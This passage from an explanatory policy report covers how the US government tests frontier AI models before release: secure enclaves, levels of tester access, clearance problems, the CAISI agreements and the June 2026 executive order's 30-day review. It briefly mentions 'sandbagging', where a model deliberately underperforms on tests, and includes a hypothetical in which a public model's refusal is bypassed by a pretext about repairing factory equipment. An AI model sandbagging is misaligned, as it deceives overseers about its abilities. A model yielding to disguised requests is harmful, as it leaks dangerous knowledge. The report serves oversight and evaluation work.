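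The speed of a model in an enclave depends heavily on the chip. For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip. The price of 100,000 tokens rose from 12 cents to $5.80. Most of the increase came from the ordinary processors, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Graphics processors with built-in enclaves, like the one in OpenMined's first trial, lose less than 5 percent of their speed. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. A similar drop on a test for dangerous abilities would make the model look safer than it is.

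Both sides still have to trust the company that makes the hardware, and one broken enclave can expose everything inside it. *AI Security Priorities* considers today's enclaves inadequate for highly sensitive national security settings and proposes stronger hardware protection for weights. An agency could instead install an enclave in its own classified facility. The questions would then stay on government premises, and the enclave would only have to protect the company's weights from the government. That seems more realistic than trusting a commercial cloud with nuclear secrets, but no agency appears to have announced such a setup.

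Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, so whoever runs the computer learns nothing about the data. Tlaie and Farrell judged the method far from ready for modern language models.

### How deep the access goes

The government and the developer have to agree on how much testers may do with the model, as well as where it runs. A government that holds a model's weights still has only shallow access if its staff can do no more than type into a chat window. A developer can also give testers deeper access while keeping the weights on its own servers, by letting them retrain a copy through its service.

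*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box testers send prompts and read the output. The developer can make this testing much more informative by supplying a version without safeguards and showing testers the model's written reasoning. The reasoning may reveal whether a poor answer came from ignorance, a refusal or an apparent lack of effort, although it does not always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

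Grey-box access adds some tools for looking inside the model or changing it. One is fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, which gives testers a better idea of what a thief with the weights could achieve. But a model fine-tuned on secret documents may repeat them, so officials would have to treat the altered weights as secret and could not return them to the company.

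Grey-box testers may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 5 percent of the time. Estimating that rate from 20 attempts gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points (√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.049), as large as the rate itself, whereas the log-probability gives the rate in a single run. Log-probabilities are much less useful for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens. Developers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

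White-box testers can inspect and alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers have used such methods on open-weight models to find harmful abilities that ordinary questioning missed, and to look for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. As of January 2026, no outside evaluators had tried this on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since designed an enclave in which auditors could record and adjust some activations without receiving the weights, according to Tinfoil (2026), the company whose software it uses.

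Governments have already had more access than the ability to query a model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American testing centres several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer grey-box access now without much added risk. Testers also need enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

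### Getting the results back to the engineers

Staff normally treat everything on a classified system as secret until a qualified reviewer decides otherwise. After a test, the reviewer can release the parts that contain no secrets, or approve a reworded version that describes the problem without the sensitive detail. The best public example of rewording is the list of warning signs for nuclear conversations that NNSA wrote for Anthropic's uncleared staff.

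The alternative is to show the full result to company employees who hold clearances. Little is public about how many employees hold them. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that OpenAI would provide cleared researchers to advise on nuclear security projects as part of its work with the national laboratories. That advice would be on projects rather than test results, but the same researchers could in principle read a secret test report if their clearances covered it.

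Changing a frontier model usually takes a team, and a cleared engineer still can't explain the problem to uncleared colleagues, so the engineer may have to ask for a change without giving the reason. The company would also have to stop the engineer from using secret knowledge of the tests to help its next model pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar arrangement for commercial secrets, the "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions.

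An example shows where information gets lost. Suppose weapons scientists know that a certain metal part tends to crack as it cools, and that an unusual heat treatment prevents this. Both facts are secret. A cleared examiner using a model on an isolated government computer names the part and asks how to keep it from cracking. The developer has supplied a version without safeguards, which recommends the secret treatment in six of 20 attempts. The examiner then tries the version meant for the public, which refuses at first but gives the same advice when she pretends to be repairing factory equipment.

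The examiner can't send the company the question or the answers. She also can't send the score with a list of the answers, because an engineer who knew that six of the 20 were right could look for the treatment that appears six times. The reviewer clears one sentence: the model gives overly specific advice about defects in certain metal parts when the user disguises the purpose.

The company's engineers now have to guess what to block, because they have never seen the examiner's question. They write 500 conversations, half from ordinary foundry workers and half from people with something to hide, and train a filter to tell the two groups apart. If the filter is too broad, it will block the foundry workers, and if it is too narrow, it will miss the examiner's question.

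The company sends the new version back, and the examiner repeats her question 20 times without getting the secret treatment. This is encouraging, but a model that gave the treatment 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20 attempts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, she would need about 300 attempts without getting the treatment. The filter also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who stole them could still extract it.

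Each verdict gives the company a little information too. If its engineers submitted ten versions, each blocking a different selection of topics, the ten pass-or-fail results could in theory distinguish among 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible secrets. The examiner can reduce this leak by limiting how often the company may resubmit, but the engineers then have fewer chances to test whether their fix works.

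## What have developers agreed to since 2024?

A company's agreement with the government determines how often the company may resubmit a model, how long examiners may keep the model and what they may tell the public. By May 2026, five American developers had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither side appears to have published the text of any agreement, so outsiders know the terms mainly from press releases and company blog posts.

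### The first two agreements

On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gave the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

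A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the two companies' memoranda with the institute as not legally binding. If either company had withheld a model, the institute could presumably have complained but not sued.

The announcement does not mention classified information. NNSA had begun its secret tests of Claude four months earlier under a separate partnership, so classified testing did not depend on these agreements. Anthropic later said it would share its approach to the nuclear work with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could make similar arrangements with NNSA.

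OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and told followers it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported. That same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI had opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead, so a federal testing agreement also helped its case against state regulation. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

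### Biden's plan for classified tests

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), known as NSM-25, set out the government's first detailed public plan for classified testing. It put the AI Safety Institute in charge of unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act on its own. It directed other agencies to develop "complementary voluntary classified testing" in their own fields. The memorandum bound only the agencies, and companies could refuse to take part.

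The institute had 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". It was to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by themselves, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

The NSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether models could detect, generate or worsen cyber threats. The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up an attack.

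Biden gave the Energy Department the most detailed instructions. It had the same 120 days to seek a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, on systems that could handle Restricted Data and secret information about threats. Biden also asked for automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the "technical and legal tooling" to move companies' models into the department's facilities quickly and securely.

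The department then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days of the memorandum, and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at a suitable classification level. It was to test the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve its performance.

Work on chemical and biological threats was to move more slowly. Several agencies had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because checking whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent works is very close to weapons research, and international treaties forbid the United States to develop chemical or biological weapons.

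Agencies were to send their test results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president at least once a year on their findings and whether their methods were good enough. Biden did not require them to publish anything.

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, about a month before the first of these deadlines. NSM-25 stayed in force under President Trump until June 2026, but its reports were for the White House, so the public cannot use them to judge how much of the plan the agencies carried out.

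When Trump rescinded NSM-25, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The complaint about vendors is unrelated to testing models for danger, but the one about ideology might be related, since NSM-25 had also asked the institute to test for discrimination and bias where appropriate. The replacement, NSPM-11, allows joint red-team exercises with "willing" companies to help secure American AI, but its public text has no timetable for testing what models know about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

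### A new name and a different emphasis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Its mission changed less than his complaint suggests. Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

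But autonomy was no longer among the named risks, and the statement did not mention bias or civil rights. Lutnick instead asked the centre to assess foreign rivals' AI, including possible hidden "backdoors", and to follow international competition. He also asked it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gave a new reason for testing American models. The plan argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, an official who finds that an American model can plan a cyberattack also learns something about future Chinese models.

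The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models, working with their developers and with agencies that understand cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. NSM-25, still in force at the time, had reserved nuclear-risk testing for the Energy Department, so CAISI's role there was probably to coordinate. The plan also called for the government to recruit leading AI researchers and keep its national security tests up to date. Its testing provisions set no deadlines and do not mention classified environments.

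The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan also says regulators should over time "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. A developer might hesitate to give CAISI a model without safeguards if the test results could later reach a regulator.

Two company posts from September 2025 show how the older agreements worked. Anthropic began by consulting the American and British centres and later gave them access at several stages of a model's development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also let testers see the scores its filters gave their prompts, so they could tell how close an attack had come to working. At critical points the two sides were in touch daily.

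According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company had worked with CAISI for more than a year on tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities. In 2025 the two extended this work to the security of OpenAI's products. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version to test its security. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed, but does not say whether CAISI received them.

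CAISI's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is much shorter. It presents the work as a way to protect American companies from AI security risks and refers readers to the two companies' posts for details.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Officials were alarmed at the time by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The day before the announcement, news broke that the administration was considering a system for clearing new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The executive order that followed in June created a separate arrangement.

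The new announcement is more specific than the one from 2024 about who may test the models and where.

| Subject | August 2024 announcement | May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Timing | Access to major new models before and after release | Evaluation before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | No mention | Developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed |
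| Other participants | The British institute, in preparing feedback | Evaluators from across the US government, who also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Classified environments | No mention | The agreements "support" testing there |
| Stated aims | Safety research and safer models | Security research, voluntary product improvements, and government knowledge of AI capabilities and international competition |

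Much of the 2026 wording describes habits or permissions. Developers have "frequently" handed over models with fewer safeguards, but that does not establish that xAI, for example, must do so. Evaluators from other agencies "may" take part, but the wording does not specify whether a company can object to a particular agency. NIST adds that the drafters left enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible because a list of tests soon goes out of date, but it also makes it harder to know what each company has promised.

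Microsoft gave the most detail of the three. It will work with NIST on "adversarial assessments", which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, and the two will develop shared data sets and procedures so that others can reproduce the tests. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, published by Microsoft, compares the work to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes. Microsoft's separate agreement with the British institute, announced the same day, includes research on safeguards and on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

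NIST also says that CAISI's earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Nextgov took these to be the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The public does not know which terms changed. It is also unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have now agreed to classified testing by CAISI and its partners, because "the agreements" in NIST's sentence about classified environments could mean the three new ones or all five.

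### How many of the tests were classified?

An agreement that "supports" classified testing allows it but does not require it, although Nextgov gave the impression that all the testing would be classified. Under the same agreement, CAISI could run a chemistry test on an unclassified network and NSA could run a classified hacking test.

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but the government has not published how many were classified, and the total includes work done before the three new companies signed. Most were probably unclassified, since Lutnick had given CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and experts can do much of the testing in biology and cybersecurity without classified information.

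A week before the CAISI announcement, the Pentagon said that seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their technology on its classified networks. Those deals could be confused with the CAISI agreements, but they cover military use of the models, not tests for danger. Insurance Journal reported that Anthropic was not among the seven because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI continued despite the dispute.

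### Why the companies signed

The main reason the companies give publicly is that the government knows things they do not. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by the American and British centres and the agencies they work with. Anthropic cited the government's expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate. OpenAI also argued that officials who work directly with frontier models can write better technical guidance for the whole industry.

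This explanation is believable because both Anthropic and OpenAI fixed weaknesses that government testers had found. A company would normally pay for such work, and few private firms could offer testers who also know what foreign intelligence services are trying to do.

The posts are also advertising. Microsoft's post twice mentions building "trust and confidence" in advanced AI, and a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals benefits if customers believe the government has examined its products. A voluntary agreement may also help the companies avoid stricter rules, although none of the three mentions wanting this. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements and said the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models, much as Altman had in 2024. Google declined to comment on its reasons, and xAI did not immediately respond to a request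 for comment.

### What the public does not know

Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department's link to it stopped working. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The text is still available, and its removal does not show that the agreements were cancelled. The announcement was the fullest official description of their terms, but it leaves out most of what a lawyer would look for in a contract.

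The announcement doesn't say whether an agency may keep a model after testing it. Testers would have a good reason to keep a version without safeguards, since they could compare later models with it. An intelligence agency might also want it as a hacking tool that never refuses a request. The announcement also doesn't say who would bear the loss if a spy stole the weights from a government computer, or if a model broke into someone else's network during a test.

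The published terms also set no deadlines. A company could provide access "before release" by delivering its model two days before the launch, too late for a serious test. The 30 days that NSM-25 gave the Energy Department would have been little use if the developer had released the model on day ten. Nothing made public requires a company to wait for the results or to change a model that does badly. NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

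It is also unclear which models the agreements cover. The 2024 announcement promised access to "major new models" without defining the term. A developer might reasonably leave out a small update, but several small updates can add up to a much more capable system. A promise of testing before release might also not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

Of the agreements' terms, the right to publish matters most to outsiders. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download and test without permission. But the detailed accounts of CAISI's 2025 tests of American systems came from the companies that made them. The agreements may let a company block publication, or CAISI may have preferred to let the companies report the results. The text of the agreements would show which is true, and whether a company can stop its results from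 going to other agencies or withdraw from the arrangement without notice.

A request under the Freedom of Information Act might reveal some of these terms. The best-known recent requests, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), seek the text of the government's later framework for reviewing models before release and information about GOLD EAGLE, a programme in which government and industry coordinate on software vulnerabilities. The non-profit group sent them to the Commerce Department, the White House science office and others on 7 August, but did not ask for the five CAISI agreements. Agencies may withhold classified material and confidential business information, but the law requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from it. A clause on how many days CAISI has to finish a test would be hard to withhold on either ground.

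## How does the 30-day review created in June 2026 work?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a way for companies to show the government their models before release, separate from the agreements with CAISI. A developer first asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The model then goes to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it before any public release. Every step is formally voluntary.

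Most of the order is about defending computer networks. It directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Early access to models serves the same purpose. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operator will want to fix them before criminals can use the model.

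### How the government decides which models are covered

The order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA until 1 August to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The order's text in the Federal Register does not describe the tests. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

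NSA's director determines which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House adviser), the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but none of them can veto the decision. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it about which models to cover, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in that decision.

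The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director judges individual models or only sets the threshold, because the phrase "such a determination" follows a passage about setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both powers, and Defense One also describes the director as deciding which systems qualify. This is the more practical reading, because the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

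The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

### The terms of access

The government's access to a covered model is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with authorized access will steal or leak the model. The requirement on use may matter most, because NSA wants to use advanced models as well as test them. Depending on how strict it is, this requirement could limit staff to testing the model or allow an intelligence agency to use it in operations. The order left these details to the framework that officials were to design with developers.

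Companies would face some risks even under good terms. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they had designed, trained and tested their models.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It therefore gives NSA's testers no power to stop the release of a model they conclude is dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

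The clause restricts only what this section of the order authorises. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the clause does not address export controls and says a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order.

### When the 30 days end

The order allows the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. News reports often wrongly say that this period ends at public release. Breaking Defense (2026) described early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also counted back from public release.

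OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows the difference, although it came before the framework existed. OpenAI gave the most powerful version, Sol, to about 20 partners on 26 June 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026), and the public launch followed on 9 July. Under the order, a 30-day review of Sol would have had to end by 26 June. If the 30 days had instead run to the public launch, the government and the partners would have had the model at the same time for almost two weeks.

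The timing of the review matters for security because each partner that receives a model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. A review that ends before the partners receive the model could still lead the developer to choose fewer partners or strengthen the safeguards. But the order does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model to everyone at once. The unpublished framework may also count the days differently, since people who know its contents have described a 30-day review before "release" without saying to whom.

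### From Mythos to the June order

The order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which the company announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. The administration had previously dismissed AI safety measures, but by early May it was considering requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials instead wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their release, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, citing The New York Times. The order adopted these officials' idea rather than the Pentagon requirement.

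On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft in which developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes the draft wording as "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners. Ninety days was therefore the maximum, and the period ended when those partners got access rather than at public release.

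The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the draft in late May, then abruptly cancelled. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed in June was nearly identical to the draft, except that it cut the review period to 30 days.

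Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. But the European figure is a minimum, whereas a developer could offer the US government ten days and still comply with the order.

### What sources have disclosed about the August framework

The White House has not published the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that it had been ready by the deadline and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that leading companies had not seen the details before officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August. They expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way.

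Companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September. Almost everything publicly known about its contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to journalists. The main account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds details from a person familiar with the briefing. The two accounts largely agree, but they may share sources, and Nolan drew partly on Axios.

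| Subject | Published order | August framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Version submitted | Covers models "under development" | As close as possible to the version for public release |
| Reviewers | NSA's director decides whether a model is covered; no testers named | Officials from several agencies |
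| Storage | "Appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements | High-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Staff access | No specific rule | Limits on "employees" during the review |
| Trusted partners | Developers and government select them together | No known list or criteria |
| Accidents | No provision | No process for companies to report them publicly |

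The reported definition of a covered model differs from the one in the order. It refers to "national security risks", which could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. It also excludes open-weight models, which the order does not. Perhaps developers are meant to use the broad description to decide when to contact the government, and NSA then applies its secret threshold, though this is a guess. One of the people who spoke to Axios in September said the government was in effect expecting companies to know when they had built a new frontier model.

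Axios' wording also leaves it unclear whose employees face limits. Nolan suggests that the developer's own staff might have to reduce or stop their use of the model while the government reviews it. This would address a danger that release rules usually don't cover, since a company may use a powerful model internally long before selling it. It would also be a heavy burden, because engineers need to use a model to fix it. The limits might instead apply to government employees, which would fit the order's requirement to guard against insider risk.

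Requesting near-final versions lets testers examine something close to what the public will get. But it leaves the developer little time to fix any problems they find, and it allows the developer to use a model internally for months without government review. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that developers should have to disclose any system that reaches the state of the art on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

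The government may be negotiating some terms separately with each company. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government reviews models under "agreed-upon security terms". In mid-August, officials were still working on testing standards and deciding what NIST and CISA would do, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September, a White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry to implement the framework.

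### One imagined model, day by day

Suppose an imaginary company, Marlow, has built a closed model, Heron. In Marlow's own tests, Heron breaks into an imitation of a well-defended corporate network without help.

On day 1, Marlow has to decide whom to call. The order refers only to "the Federal Government". According to Axios' sources, companies still had no clear answer in September about how to begin. Marlow calls its usual contact at CAISI, who passes the request to the NSA.

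NSA needs to test Heron to find out whether it is covered, but the order provides for access only to models that are already covered. If the benchmark's tasks are secret, NSA can't send them to Marlow's ordinary servers. Marlow may therefore have to put Heron on a classified system before the 30 days begin, and perhaps before the promised confidentiality terms apply. The order sets no deadline for NSA's decision, which takes two weeks in this example.

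On day 15, the NSA director designates Heron as a covered frontier model. The order does not require the director to give reasons and provides no appeal. If Heron had scored below the threshold, this review would have ended here, though CAISI could still have tested the model under its own agreement with Marlow.

If the 30 days start with the designation, they last until day 44. They might instead start when the testers receive a working copy. If they start with the designation and preparing the copy takes the first five of those days, the testers have only 25 left.

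On day 20, a tester discovers that Heron can exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular office router. The new clearinghouse could warn the router's manufacturer, which needs to know about the flaw to fix it. But the order does not require testers to report such discoveries, and NSA might want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

On day 28, Marlow finishes a version of Heron with stronger safeguards. The testers have already spent almost two weeks on the old version. Neither the order nor the leaked accounts make clear whether Marlow has to send the new version, or whether sending it restarts the review period.

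On day 44, the testers conclude that Heron's safeguards are still easy to bypass. The order does not require them to give Marlow a report, and Marlow may go ahead whatever they found. The unpublished terms presumably determine whether the government has to delete its copy.

On day 45, the trusted partners, which Marlow and the government chose together, get access to Heron. Marlow wanted to include a foreign bank and the NSA objected, but the order does not specify who decides when they disagree. It gives only the purposes of early access, which are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might benefit from covered models. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing partners.

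Marlow releases Heron to the public on day 59. The order does not set a length for the partner stage, so Marlow could have released it on day 46 or waited a year.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The White House text does not mention covered frontier models or the 30-day review, but the facilities and methods it calls for could be useful for both.

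One of these is an AI "test range" for national security uses. The memorandum does not describe the range. Armed forces use the word "range" for an area for firing weapons safely, and a cyber range is an imitation network for practising attacks. An AI range could let several agencies test a model against the same targets. Officials had until 3 September to produce a plan that included the range and high-security computing centres that could run advanced models. The range itself has no deadline and depends on funding from Congress.

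NSPM-11 requires standard testing methods, which were due by 3 October. Without a common method, two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, for example if one allows it 20 attempts at a hacking task and the other allows one. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and neither the methods nor the plan for the range appears to be public.

The memorandum also ended Biden's NSM-25. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers much of what Biden had asked NSA to do on cyber threats, but neither of Trump's directives publicly replaces NSM-25's plans for nuclear, biological and chemical tests. A model that was poor at hacking but exceptionally good at designing biological viruses would fall outside the order. Agencies could still test it under the agreements with CAISI or with the developer's separate consent.

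### Who was taking part by December 2026

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a list of participants, and no developer or agency appears to have named a model reviewed under the August framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), published in mid-October, lists among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

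Nolan reported that the companies at the 4 August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. Forlini adds Microsoft and several smaller companies. The process is voluntary, so agreeing to it does not commit a company to submitting any particular model. Nvidia is also better known for its chips than for its models. NSA's deputy director discussed the programme later that month but did not identify any participants or disclose whether NSA had received an unreleased model.

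Anthropic has made the most detailed public commitment. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, it promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for their tests. The government is to have time to test the models "before broad release", but not necessarily before other partners receive them.

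Meta's participation is less clear. Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for White House review in June, while the White House still hoped for an agreement with Meta. Meta attended the August meeting, but that does not show whether it signed an agreement or submitted a model.

The government reviewed some models before the framework was ready. It worked with Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after their release, and with OpenAI before the public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the first release to a small group at the government's request, in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Companies and officials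 were already cooperating, but these cases don't show how the August framework works.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released on 3 September, is the most likely early candidate for a review under the framework. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions a government review or a designation as a covered model.

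A review may have taken place despite the omission, since the framework's confidentiality terms could prevent OpenAI from disclosing one. A full 30-day review before 3 September was possible, but it would have had to start by 4 August, the day officials presented the framework to the companies. A shorter review, or tests under OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI, would have fitted more easily.

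## What has government testing found so far?

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published about five reports on named models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because NIST's May announcement does not define "evaluation" and one report can cover several models. Still, the public can read only a small part of the work. It is probably the least sensitive part, because the published reports rely on public benchmarks and on private ones that appear to be unclassified.

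Most of what is known about the rest comes from developers. A published report gives scores and methods that other researchers can question. A company's statement that the government tested its model is weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to include. Often there is no statement, which could mean that nobody tested the model, that the testers found nothing, or that the result is secret.

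### The published reports

The first two reports came from tests that Britain and the United States ran jointly in late 2024 on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI, the British institute, lists both as "pre-deployment" evaluations. The models are now obsolete, but the reports show that a government can test an unreleased American model and publish a report on the tests.

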